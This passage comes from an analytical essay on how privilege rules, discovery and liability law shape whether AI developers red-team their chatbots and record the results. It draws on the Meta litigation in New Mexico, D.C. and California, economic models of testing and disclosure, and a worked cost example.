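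This caution extends to testing before anything has gone wrong. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes the study as finding that lawyers tried to prevent risk assessments that used red labels or otherwise showed "significant or glaring vulnerabilities". Court losses seem to have made lawyers more cautious. After a federal court ordered Capital One to share a report on the theft of 100 million customers' data, lawyers cut back further on written reports and recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022).

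Chatbot red-teaming differs from a breach investigation, which looks back at one event and can be done poorly without sinking the company. Red-teaming is part of building the product, so keeping the results from engineers would defeat much of its purpose. This is probably why the two-track model appeals to lawyers. But the engineers' own tests are still open to discovery under that model, and they may be all the plaintiff needs for a deception claim like New Mexico's.

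### Losing protection by citing the results

A company can also waive, or lose, privilege by disclosing the protected material. Judges are especially likely to find a waiver if the company reveals the favourable part of a document in court and withholds the rest, which lawyers call using privilege as both a sword and a shield.

A company that claims privilege over its safety tests will have difficulty using them as evidence that it was careful. Meta says its red-team tests led it not to launch the product described in the June 2025 report. If lawyers had commissioned those tests and a Meta witness had described them to the jury as proof of the company's care, New Mexico could have argued that fairness required Meta to hand over the full results.

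Two recent rulings on lawyers' AI tests suggest how far a waiver may extend. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors' lawyers tested ChatGPT before suing and used some of the results in their complaint. According to K&L Gates' *Generative AI Data, Attorney-Client Privilege, and the Work Product Doctrine* (2026), the court treated the unused prompts and results as opinion work product and limited the waiver to those the lawyers had relied on. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes narrower protection in the other ruling. The court protected prompts that lawyers wrote but testifying witnesses never used, but not prompts that lawyers gave to investigators or the client's witnesses.

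Eichen and colleagues conclude that the safest course is to tell regulators and the public as little as possible, or nothing, about privileged red-teaming. A developer cannot follow this advice for tests whose detailed results it publishes in a system card, and it cannot easily follow it where a law requires disclosure.

### A privilege for self-criticism

Some companies have argued for a different protection, a privilege for self-critical analysis, which would not depend on lawyers. It would let an organisation keep candid reviews of its own failures out of court, because the public benefits from these reviews and people will be less frank if opponents can read them.

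The idea comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital*, a 1970 decision by a federal trial court in Washington. A dead patient's estate sued the hospital for malpractice and asked for the minutes of staff meetings at which doctors had reviewed his care. The judge ruled that the estate could not have them without showing exceptional necessity. He reasoned that doctors would not criticise each other's work constructively if their remarks could become evidence against a colleague.

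Companies later tried to extend this reasoning to other subjects, including workplace safety. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee from before his accident. The Ninth Circuit listed four conditions that a document would have to meet if the privilege existed:

- It results from a critical analysis by the party claiming protection.
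- The public has a strong interest in preserving the free flow of that kind of information.
- Discovery would reduce that flow.
- The organisation expected the document to stay confidential and has kept it so.

The court held that the privilege does not cover routine safety reviews done before an accident. Companies already have strong reasons to do these reviews, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow, so the judges did not believe that discovery would deter many companies. They did not decide whether the privilege exists, and in 2000 the same court noted that it had still not recognised the privilege.

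Red-teaming before a launch closely resembles the reviews in *Dowling*. A developer could easily meet the first two conditions, and could meet the fourth if it had not published the results. To meet the third, it would have to persuade a judge that AI companies, unlike shipping companies, would test less if they had to disclose the results. An investigation after a chatbot had contributed to a teenager's death would be closer to *Bredice*, because the developer would be examining its employees' mistakes in a particular case.

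Most courts are reluctant to create new privileges because each one hides relevant evidence. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to create one for confidential reviews of academics seeking tenure, although the university argued that reviewers would be less candid without one. Judges also tend to think legislatures are better placed to weigh such interests. Many states now have statutes protecting hospital peer review, the type of review at issue in *Bredice*.

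New Mexico is a particularly difficult place to argue for a new privilege. Under Rule 11-501, the only privileges are those that come from the constitution, the rules of evidence or other rules adopted by the state's supreme court, and the rules of evidence do not include one for self-critical analysis. No known decision of the state's appeal courts recognises one either. The legislature's power to create privileges is also limited. In *Ammerman v. Hubbard Broadcasting* (1976), the state supreme court held that a statute could not give journalists a privilege in court, because only the court could make such rules. In 1988 the court accepted a statute keeping medical peer review confidential, but allowed a litigant to obtain material that was critical to the case. A statute protecting AI tests would probably need the supreme court's agreement too.

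Schwarcz and colleagues propose a compromise for cybersecurity. Companies could keep their incident-response work confidential without routing it through lawyers, but they would have to disclose specified technical evidence and analysis. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a developer might have to reveal its prompts and failure rates while keeping its engineers' frank discussion of the causes private. That would probably help engineers more than it would help Meta, because New Mexico showed the jury the failure rates.

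### A D.C. judge applies the crime-fraud exception

Privilege does not cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. The D.C. attorney general used this exception against Meta in a consumer protection lawsuit he filed in October 2023. Meta had handed over four documents in discovery. Between March and August 2025, the District told Meta that the documents might contain legal advice, and Meta demanded them back.

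Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately and ruled against Meta on October 23, 2025, in the D.C. Superior Court's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The documents are messages between researchers from November 2022 to July 2023. By then Meta already faced the large group of federal lawsuits in California over harm to young users. According to the order:

- Two documents relayed advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it.
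- One discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health.
- One recounted legal advice about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

In D.C., the exception also covers misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams noted that counsel had explicitly advised the researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their work, among other things. She found probable cause to believe Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its liability in the California litigation.

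Probable cause is a low standard, and Williams stated in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit a crime, fraud or other misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and told Bloomberg Law that the messages were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025). This denial does not fully address the order, because a lawyer can stop a study or have a sentence removed from a proposal without anyone deleting a finding.

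Meta won on the separate question of waiver. The District argued that the company had waived privilege when an executive said in a 2021 interview that Meta did not bury research whose implications it disliked. Williams rejected this because the executive had revealed no legal advice, and the District had not alleged that he spoke to gain an advantage in litigation. On this reasoning, a company could probably defend its testing in general terms in the press without losing privilege.

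In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider and said Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). *Judge Blocks Meta's Bid to Hide Key Documents*, by Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents families suing Meta, reports that she also denied the company permission to appeal immediately and gave it until January 12 to produce the documents.

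This ruling came from the D.C. Superior Court, the District's local trial court, though some reports mistakenly call it federal. The court is equivalent to a state court, and its rulings do not bind judges in California or New Mexico.

### Two California judges disagree

On January 12, 2026, the federal court in California handling the young users' lawsuits declined to apply the exception to the same four documents. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning at length. Berman cites a June date, but the wording matches the January order. The court accepted that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, could fall within the exception, then checked whether that had happened.

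Two of the documents concerned a proposal for a research project called MYST. Employees had discussed changing some of its language but had not done so, and Meta had produced seven versions of the study. The third concerned the redesign of the same study, and the messages Meta had withheld contained no discussion of altering evidence. In the fourth, lawyers had suggested changes to a set of slides, and the slides did change, but Meta confirmed that it still had the earlier versions. The court ordered Meta to produce the versions it had not yet produced so that the plaintiffs could compare them. It left the plaintiffs free to try again if those versions did not exist.

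Part of the disagreement is about law, since the California court applied Ninth Circuit standards. That court also considered sworn statements from the employees involved, which Williams had refused to consider. But the judges differed mainly over what counted as misconduct. Williams objected to advice that made Meta's liability harder to establish, whereas the California court looked for lost evidence.

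On January 15 the Los Angeles court handling similar state lawsuits went further in Meta's favour. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on what direction future research should take, how to describe the research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

The California test is easier to apply, because a judge can compare two versions of a document, but it works less well for research that never happens. If a lawyer persuades a company not to test whether its chatbot flirts with children, there is no earlier version to recover, and privilege may hide the reason. Williams's approach could cover that advice, but it could also cover a lawyer's correction of a careless sentence. New Mexico's exception, in rule 11-503, refers only to crime or fraud, so a judge there might hesitate to apply her approach to other misconduct.

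### The business groups' objection and the appeal

Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals, the District's highest court, for a writ of mandamus, an order that would make Williams correct her decision before the case ended. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses that includes Meta, supported the request on January 26. They argued in *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram, LLC* (2026) that Williams's reasoning threatened routine legal advice.

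Lawyers regularly warn employees that a court may one day read what they write. The groups gave the example of an employee who loosely writes "this is negligence" in a note, which could sound like the company's own conclusion. They argued that advice to avoid such phrases could count as obscuring liability under Williams's approach. They also objected to her January order, in which she called the messages "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud". They wrote that if evidence related to the alleged fraud were enough to defeat privilege, any company accused of fraud would risk losing it.

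The groups were right that making a claim harder to prove is not misconduct in itself. A lawyer who tells a tester to write "the chatbot failed 120 of 200 prompts" instead of "our chatbot is a predator" improves the record. But Williams described advice to remove research because investigators might use it, which is more like telling the tester to leave out the 120 failures and would make the record less accurate. The groups' better argument was that Williams should have looked at the employees' sworn statements before deciding which kind of advice Meta had received.

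The Court of Appeals denied the petition on July 16, 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the judges said they would intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also summarised the decision as finding no clear and indisputable error. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Williams was right, and it could still disagree with her in an ordinary appeal.

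### Lawyers who give business advice

The federal judges in California continued to reject the crime-fraud argument. The Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Peter Kang again ordered Meta to produce an original slide deck while protecting employees' messages with the lawyers who wanted it changed. In August, during a trial of several states' claims, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave a simpler reason to disclose much of the same material. She said that privilege does not cover a lawyer's comments on ongoing research because they are business advice.

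The dispute was about whether Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher whom New Mexico had also tried to subpoena, could testify for the states that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes Gonzalez Rogers as refusing to protect a lawyer "with a business hat on" who "told him to change things". She did not allow all of his testimony, and planned to examine each communication separately. She protected one exhibit that was entirely a lawyer's opinion and doubted that his work on virtual reality was relevant.

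She also explained that if a lawyer gives a researcher privileged advice to change a report and the company then publishes a revised version, the conversation can stay secret, but the researcher can still describe what was in the original, apart from any legal content. A jury could therefore learn that the first draft of a red-team report gave a failure rate and the final version did not, and jurors might well guess why even if they were never told.

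A few days later the states revealed at the same trial that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Law360's *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction* reports that he replied, "this is all news to me". If that was true, the lawyers had kept safety information from someone who could have acted on it. Meta settled with the states the next day, so an appeal court may never review Gonzalez Rogers's remarks in that case.

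A privilege claim can help a company even if it fails, because checking thousands of documents takes time. In March 2026, plaintiffs in the California litigation said they would seek sanctions after Meta withdrew privilege claims over more than 73,841 documents and produced them months after fact discovery closed, according to *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026). In New Mexico, Biedscheid did not order Meta to produce a withheld document until the day of opening statements. Lawyers who receive a test report that late have little time to question the people who wrote it or to find an expert who can explain it.

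## Does the prospect of a lawsuit give developers a reason to test less?

The prospect of a lawsuit can give a developer a reason to test less, mainly when the company expects a bad result to cost it money even if it fixes the fault. Legal privilege rarely covers an ordinary product test, so a developer has to assume that an opponent in court may read the results. But skipping the test is also risky, because a company can be liable for harm from a fault it never found. Which risk is greater depends on how likely a serious fault is, how much it costs to fix, and whether courts treat a company that found and fixed a fault better than one that never looked.

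### Why knowing about a fault can cost more

American courts usually punish a company more heavily for a danger it knew about. Punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation, are meant to punish the defendant and deter others, and a plaintiff who wants them must prove something worse than carelessness. In California that means malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. New Mexico juries can award punitive damages for reckless or wanton conduct, among other things. A company can consciously disregard a risk only if it knows about it, so plaintiffs' lawyers look for a document showing that it knew, and a dated red-team report would be strong evidence.

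The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1981 California appeal. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could leak when another car hit it from behind at low speed, and Ford sold the car without making inexpensive changes that would have helped. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford was punished for selling the car despite the test results, not for running the tests, but the tests were a large part of the proof.

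A social media addiction trial in Los Angeles ended in the same week as New Mexico's jury trial. The Los Angeles jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, according to SentiSense's *Meta's Court Debacles Raise Concerns Over AI R&D and Consumer Safety*. New Mexico asked for civil penalties instead of punitive damages, but what Meta knew mattered in that case too.

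A general counsel could conclude from this that not testing is the safest legal choice. If the company never tests how its chatbot handles conversations about self-harm, it will have no record of the chatbot failing such a test, and a plaintiff will have to prove some other way that the company knew about the problem.

### The duty to test

Product liability law limits what a company can gain by testing less. In negligence cases, courts hold a manufacturer to the standard of an expert on its own product. *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), a federal appeal about asbestos, held that this includes a duty to test, and that the amount of testing should match the danger. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of product liability law, treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. A court may therefore treat a company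 that skipped an obvious test as if it had known the result.

Similarly, New Mexico's supreme court held in *Stevenson v. Louis Dreyfus Corp.* (1991) that a company makes a misleading statement "knowingly" under the state's consumer protection law if it knew the statement was misleading or should have known through reasonable diligence. If Meta had told parents that its chatbots were safe without ever testing them, the state could have argued that reasonable diligence includes testing them.

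The duty to test is weaker in practice than it sounds, because many courts do not let a plaintiff sue over a missing test alone. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a case about breast implants, a California appeals court refused to recognise a separate duty to carry out long-term tests, partly because nobody could say what those tests would have found. The plaintiff usually has to show that the product was defective or the warning inadequate, and that testing would have exposed the problem. This is harder to prove if the company never tested. Jurors are also likely to be angrier at a company that knew about a problem than at one that should have known.

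Chatbots are easier than implants to test after someone has been harmed. A plaintiff's expert can send a chatbot the prompts that the developer should have tried, and count the failures. Common Sense Media did something like this with Meta AI in 2025, without access to internal records. But the expert needs the version of the model that the victim used, and developers replace their models every few months.

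Lawyers in some courts are still arguing over whether this body of law applies to chatbots. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, reports that legal experts believe Section 230 does not protect AI companies, and that these companies could face ordinary product liability and negligence claims. If they are right, AI developers have more to fear from an undiscovered fault than social media companies did for most of the past thirty years.

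### Three models of testing and disclosure

Economists have studied the closely related question of whether a seller that must disclose whatever it learns about its product will still try to learn anything. Discovery differs from a disclosure rule because the company hands over documents only to an opponent in a lawsuit, often years later. But in both cases, the company cannot count on keeping bad results secret.

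Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, considered sellers who can test quality at no cost and better than consumers can. They found that such a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they called paradoxical.

Suppose a toaster maker can test for free and may keep the result quiet. Buyers know this and expect a maker with a good result to advertise it, so they treat silence as a sign of a bad result. The maker is better off testing and publishing any result except the worst. Now suppose the law requires makers to publish every result they have. Buyers then conclude that a silent maker never tested, and they assume its toasters are average, so a maker can avoid publishing a bad result by not testing.

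The result depends on whether users, judges and jurors accept "we never tested for that" as an innocent answer. A chatbot developer benefits from saying it only if they do. The duty to test exists to stop them from accepting that answer.

In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) divided information that people must pay to acquire into two kinds: information that can raise the value of the thing for sale, and information that only helps predict its value. A homeowner who learns that the roof will leak can repair it before rain ruins the ceiling, but one who learns only that house prices will fall next year can only sell quickly. Shavell concluded that sellers who are allowed to keep quiet spend more on information than is good for society, because they profit from good news and conceal bad news. He therefore favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers. He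 was less sure about buyers, who may not look for useful information at all unless they can keep it to themselves.

On Shavell's reasoning, disclosure should do little harm to red-teaming, which is valuable mostly because developers can fix what they find. But a later paper, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, shows that this conclusion depends on the seller and the buyer being equally informed at the start. If owners know more about their assets before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. AI developers surely do know more about their chatbots before testing them. An engineer who has used a chatbot every day for a month has a fair idea of how it will do on a self-harm test, and companies that expect the worst results have the most reason not to run one.

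Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, added liability to the analysis. In their model, each firm makes a different product and can pay to learn how much harm it causes, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. Consumers know the general spread of risks but cannot see whether a particular firm has tested. Polinsky and Shavell first assume that firms pay nothing for the harm they cause.

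Extending an example in their appendix shows the main effect. Nine buyers in ten value a product at $5 and the tenth values it at $7. The product costs nothing to make. There is an 80% chance that it causes each buyer $4 of harm and a 20% chance that it causes each buyer $6.

- If the firm does not test, buyers expect $4.40 of harm. The firm charges $0.60, everyone buys, and it earns $0.60 per potential customer.
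- If the firm tests and must disclose, it can charge $1. Everyone buys if the harm is $4, but only one buyer in ten if it is $6. On average it earns $0.82, so the test was worth $0.22.
- If the firm tests and may stay silent, it can hide the bad result and go on charging about $0.60, as long as most silent firms have not tested. On average it earns $0.92, so the test was worth $0.32.

A firm whose test costs $0.25 will therefore run it only if it is allowed to hide a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell prove that firms always have more reason to test when disclosure is voluntary, but they do not conclude that secrecy is better. Customers of the firm that hides its result pay $0.60 for a product that does them $6 of harm. Society may gain or lose from voluntary disclosure, depending on whether the extra good results that firms publish are worth more than the bad results they hide.

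Making firms pay for harm only when they were careless doesn't change the model's conclusions, because every firm in the model takes proper care and never has to pay. Under strict liability, where firms pay for all harm regardless of care, the disclosure rule stops mattering. Consumers know they will receive compensation and no longer care about the risk, while the firm still has some reason to test because it wants to know its future costs.

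Polinsky and Shavell also point out that if the government could dictate exactly how much firms test, it should simply require them to disclose everything. Regulators know too little to dictate testing that precisely. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test them with a heavier rider or to test how long the brake cables last.

Polinsky and Shavell's model does not quite describe Meta's position. Its firms cannot repair a fault after finding it, and their liability never depends on what they knew. Whether a company could repair a fault and what it knew both matter a great deal in a case like New Mexico's.

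Higher penalties for silence can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies sellers who must pay damages if they are caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. As the damages or the chance of getting caught rises, sellers disclose less often. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect to collect damages will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. That reason would not fully apply in New Mexico, because civil penalties go to the state and not to the people who used Instagram.

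### A worked example

A simple model can include both repair and knowledge. Suppose a firm has built a chatbot and is deciding whether to red-team it before release. The firm cares only about money, and a test is certain to find a serious fault if there is one. It tests if

*c* + *p*[min(*f*, *K*) + *s*] < *p*(*U* + *d*)

where

- *c* is the cost of the test
- *p* is the chance of a serious fault
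- *f* is the cost of fixing it
- *K* is the liability for shipping a fault the firm knows about
- *s* is the cost of having a bad result on record, even after fixing the fault
- *U* is the liability for a fault the firm does not know about
- *d* is the extra penalty for not having tested

The left side is the expected cost of testing. The firm pays for the test and, if it finds a fault, either fixes it or ships the product anyway, whichever is cheaper. The right side is the expected cost of not testing.

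In an invented example, *c* = 1, *f* = 10, *K* = 60 and *U* = 20, all in millions of dollars, and the chance of a fault is 30%.

| Penalties | Cost of testing | Cost of not testing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0, *d* = 0 | 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | Test |
| *s* = 8, *d* = 0 | 1 + 0.3 × 18 = 6.4 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | Don't test |
| *s* = 8, *d* = 5 | 1 + 0.3 × 18 = 6.4 | 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 | Test |

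The $60 million liability for shipping a known fault does not appear in these calculations, because the firm would rather spend $10 million on the repair. A court could raise that liability to $600 million without discouraging the firm from testing. But the firm stops testing once *s*, the penalty for finding and fixing a fault, passes about $6.7 million, unless the law also penalises firms that never tested.

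Faults that are expensive to fix are an exception. If the repair costs $25 million, the expected cost of testing is 1 + 0.3 × 25 = $8.5 million, against $6 million for not testing, even with no penalty for the record. A firm that finds the fault has to spend $25 million or risk $60 million, whereas a firm that doesn't know about it risks only $20 million. Here the heavy penalty for known faults does discourage testing, and the penalty for not having tested would have to exceed about $8.3 million to make testing the less expensive choice. Retraining a chatbot's model, or giving up a product that teenagers like, is expensive compared with changing the chatbot's standing instructions.

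A firm may also skip testing because faults are rare. If the chance of a fault is 5% instead of 30%, testing costs 1.5 and not testing costs 1, so the firm skips the test even if plaintiffs' lawyers give it no reason to. With these figures, it tests only if the chance of a fault is above 10%.

The firm could also test and write almost nothing down, an option the formula leaves out. Suppose this avoids the $8 million penalty for the record but raises the cost of the repair from $10 million to $13 million, because engineers have to work from memory and conversation. Unrecorded testing then costs $4.9 million (1 + 0.3 × 13), less than either recorded testing or no testing. Adding the penalty for not testing does not change this, since the firm did test. Recorded testing becomes the cheapest choice only if the penalty for the record falls below $3 million. A legal duty to test can therefore get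 firms to test but still leave engineers with poor records. In reality the firm would not escape the penalty completely, because an opponent can question its engineers under oath.

Legal incentives weaken when penalties are delayed. Olson notes that many details of the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal had been public for nearly ten years before Meta's $25 billion penalty. A firm that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats $20 million due in ten years as about $7.7 million today. With that discount, not testing costs the firm only $2.3 million, so it releases the chatbot untested, even if a record of test results would not increase its penalty.

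Other considerations give the firm reasons to test. A company whose chatbot talks a child into self-harm loses customers as well as having to pay damages. Safety researchers who can't do their work may quit or talk to the press. Regulators can demand test results or delay a launch. A developer also has to test to build a product that works at all.

The largest omission is harm for which the firm is never held liable. Most people harmed by a chatbot will never sue, and many will not know that it harmed them. Suppose an undetected fault does $100 million of harm and the firm pays only $20 million of that. On the original figures, the test saves society 0.3 × (100 − 10) − 1 = $26 million on average, but saves the firm only $2 million. So a penalty on the record that is trivial compared with the harm can be enough to stop a very worthwhile test.

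### Where the June 2025 report fits

By Meta's account of the June 2025 report, the company did what a developer should do under the model. It tested a chatbot, found serious faults and did not launch it. The cost of the fix was whatever Meta gave up by withholding the product, and Meta never became liable for shipping a known fault. If that account is right, any harm the results did to Meta at trial was purely a penalty for having a bad result on record, which is the kind of penalty most likely to discourage further testing.

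The verdict does not show how large that penalty was, but even a small share of the total could matter. If jurors set the penalty $100 higher for each of the 75,000 violations because of the failure rates, the tests cost Meta $7.5 million. That would be enough to stop the firm in the invented example from testing. But the liability for an undiscovered fault would also be far greater for a real chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people, so Meta could still have good reason to test. The press coverage also did Meta some harm, regardless of how the figures affected the jury.

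On McCoy's account, the product was already deployed, so the same exhibit plays a different role in the model. Until June 2025, Meta would have faced liability for a fault it had not found, plus any extra penalty for failing to look for it before release. Once it had the report, it would have been shipping a known fault unless it made repairs promptly. Using the report to prove that Meta kept shipping a known fault encourages companies to test early and fix what they find, at least when they can afford the fix.

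A single report can also be both an unfair burden and fair evidence. If Meta withheld the chatbot it tested but left a released one running on the same faulty model, the report would burden Meta unfairly over the withheld chatbot but be fair evidence that it knew of the fault in the released one. The incentive the trial created therefore depends on the fact that the two sides disputed, and other developers have to guess at it. A cautious developer will probably assume the worse version, in which Meta was penalized for a product it never launched.

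A judge can reduce the penalty attached to a test record without excluding it. If jurors learn that the company withheld or repaired the product, they may count the test in its favour, in which case *s* falls below zero. Testing a product and fixing it is good evidence of reasonable care, especially in a negligence case. It is unclear whether the New Mexico jury heard Meta's claim that it had not launched the product.

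### The argument after the verdicts

The most forceful warning came from Mike Masnick, a long-standing critic of Meta, who objected to both verdicts within days in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What*. Much of his article is about Section 230, but he also argued that some of the most damaging evidence came from employees who had raised safety concerns and discussed trade-offs in good faith. In his view, the lesson for every general counsel in Silicon Valley was that "ignorance is safer than inquiry". If such discussions become exhibits, he wrote, the rational response is to stop assessing risks and stop writing things down.

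CNBC's Jonathan Vanian applied the point to AI in an article that Currier (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in studying how AI affects users and publishing the findings, and must now consider whether to keep funding that research or suppress it.

Masnick is right that the prospect of a lawsuit tempts companies to test less, but he overstates the effect. He predicted that no company would let anyone raise concerns again, but companies also face liability for faults they should have found, and they benefit from finding them early. His argument is strongest for a company that fixed a problem it found and still had its own memo used against it in court. It is weak if the company left the problem alone, because the law is supposed to penalize that.

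In *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, Eberly describes the more specific worry that companies may focus on technical questions about their models and neglect the effects on people, especially children. This fits the exception for expensive repairs. A red-team test might reveal a bad answer that an engineer can fix in a week. A study of lonely teenagers might reveal that the chatbot harms them because they use it for four hours a day, and fixing that would mean making a successful product less engaging. A company afraid of lawsuits has much more reason to avoid the study than the red-team test.

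Renée DiResta instead argued in *Participation Trophies and Million-Dollar Verdicts* that the cases were dangerous for Meta because they concerned whether its products were harmful by design and whether its public assurances went further than its own evidence justified. Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute similarly said that platforms "can no longer hide behind empty safety claims". Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, also thought the internal findings seemed to contradict the company's public image.

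A deception claim requires a gap between what a company knows and what it tells people, and a company can close that gap by being more candid as well as by learning less. In the New Mexico case, this is the best reply to Masnick. If Meta had told parents how often its chatbots failed, the same figures would have been poor evidence of deceit. But candour is only a partial defence. The Los Angeles jury found negligence as well as a failure to warn, and a company that publishes a high failure rate and does nothing about it can still face a negligence claim.

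Other replies defend the verdicts without directly answering the point about incentives. Pixel Envy's *A Different Perspective on the ‘Design Choices’ Social Media Company Verdicts* says some of Masnick's arguments are good, but calls it extraordinary to suggest that "we should allow companies to do knowingly harmful things" and leave everyone else to deal with the results. Masnick could agree that companies shouldn't knowingly cause harm and still ask what happens to those that deliberately avoid finding out whether their products are harmful.

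Tech Policy Press' *The Jury Has Spoken on Big Tech. Now It's US Lawmakers' Turn* emphasised that the public gained from discovery, which produced evidence no legislature had seen before, including a Meta survey in which 85% of clinicians said social media can be addictive. This benefit came from research that Meta did when it had less reason to expect a jury to read it. Lawmakers who want such research to continue cannot rely on discovery alone.

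The verdicts may also lead companies to examine their products more closely. In Riley's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments*, the lawyer Casey Waughn said there could be more of an expectation that a platform "is designed appropriately". A company can hardly meet that expectation without studying its design, and its lawyers will want to know what faults a plaintiff's expert could find.

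A company might fear its own research because of leaks as well as lawsuits. In September 2021, during the uproar over documents leaked by whistleblower Frances Haugen, Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether Meta should stop studying its products' harm to users' mental health, according to *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026). In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that the leak had shown him how people could misinterpret and misrepresent such work. He objected to publishing research, not to doing it. A rule that kept every safety test out of court would not reduce the risk of a leak.

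## Have companies tested or recorded less since such records reached court?

There is no known evidence that AI developers have tested their chatbots less, or recorded less, because a New Mexico jury heard Meta's test results in February 2026. Companies have had less than ten months to react, and outsiders see mostly what developers choose to publish. Meta did tighten its control over sensitive research after a leak in 2021, and former employees say some studies of young users never happened as a result.

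### Zuckerberg's question after the leak

On September 14, 2021, the Wall Street Journal published a story based on Meta research that Frances Haugen had leaked. In that research, 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them unhappier when they already disliked their bodies. The next day, Zuckerberg emailed senior executives to ask whether Meta should change how it studied social problems. New Mexico obtained the email in discovery, and it became public on February 5, 2026, a few days before opening statements. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of an article by The Verge, quotes the exchange at length. The subject line included "privileged and confidential".

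Zuckerberg complained in an email that companies attract less criticism if they study their products less. Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", he wrote, and this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought YouTube was deliberately ignoring problems. Meta reported more child sexual abuse material than Apple, which he believed made it look as if Meta's platforms had more of it. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* (2026) treats the email as a proposal to cut back on such research. The quoted passages are more ambivalent, because he also wrote that Meta deserved praise for studying these problems.

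At least two executives wanted the research to continue. Javier Olivan, then a vice-president, called it "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to problems clearly correlated with the use of Meta's products. David Ginsberg, another vice-president, largely agreed and added that the work helped Meta make a good product. Guy Rosen, who led integrity work, then listed several ways to reorganise. The options ranged from centralising the teams that studied highly sensitive topics, so that Meta could better control access to their work, to disbanding those teams and hiring outsiders when necessary. The executives recommended centralising. They planned to announce the change shortly after Adam Mosseri testified to Congress, but he objected that the news would leak and "make it look like I was hiding something", and Meta announced it before he testified.

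These emails are good evidence of motive because the executives wrote them to each other at the time. They show that Meta's chief executive considered changing how the company studied harm because of bad publicity, and that his colleagues chose tighter control instead of the most drastic cuts. The executives were more immediately worried about leaks than trials, but the two are hard to separate because a leak can lead to a lawsuit. The news site Context reports that dozens of later child safety lawsuits drew heavily on Haugen's documents.

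*Meta facebook leak lockdown*, a 2021 report by The Verge, described a second, stricter review of ten of the 70 talks that Meta had already approved for an internal research summit. Nick Clegg and other senior leaders also slowed the release of integrity research inside the company by asking for another review before staff shared reports, even in private groups. According to *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, a TechCrunch story, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics, including children and harassment, six weeks after the leak and suggested, among other things, that researchers involve lawyers in their work.

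The Verge found that Meta's new instructions told some researchers to distinguish what their data could support from their opinions, which a good academic reviewer would also ask for. Another reported rule is harder to defend as quality control. After Babel, a newsletter critical of social media, says researchers could not use words like "illegal" or "non-compliant" even where the words plainly applied. An engineer reading such a report might not realise how urgent the problem was.

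### What two former researchers allege

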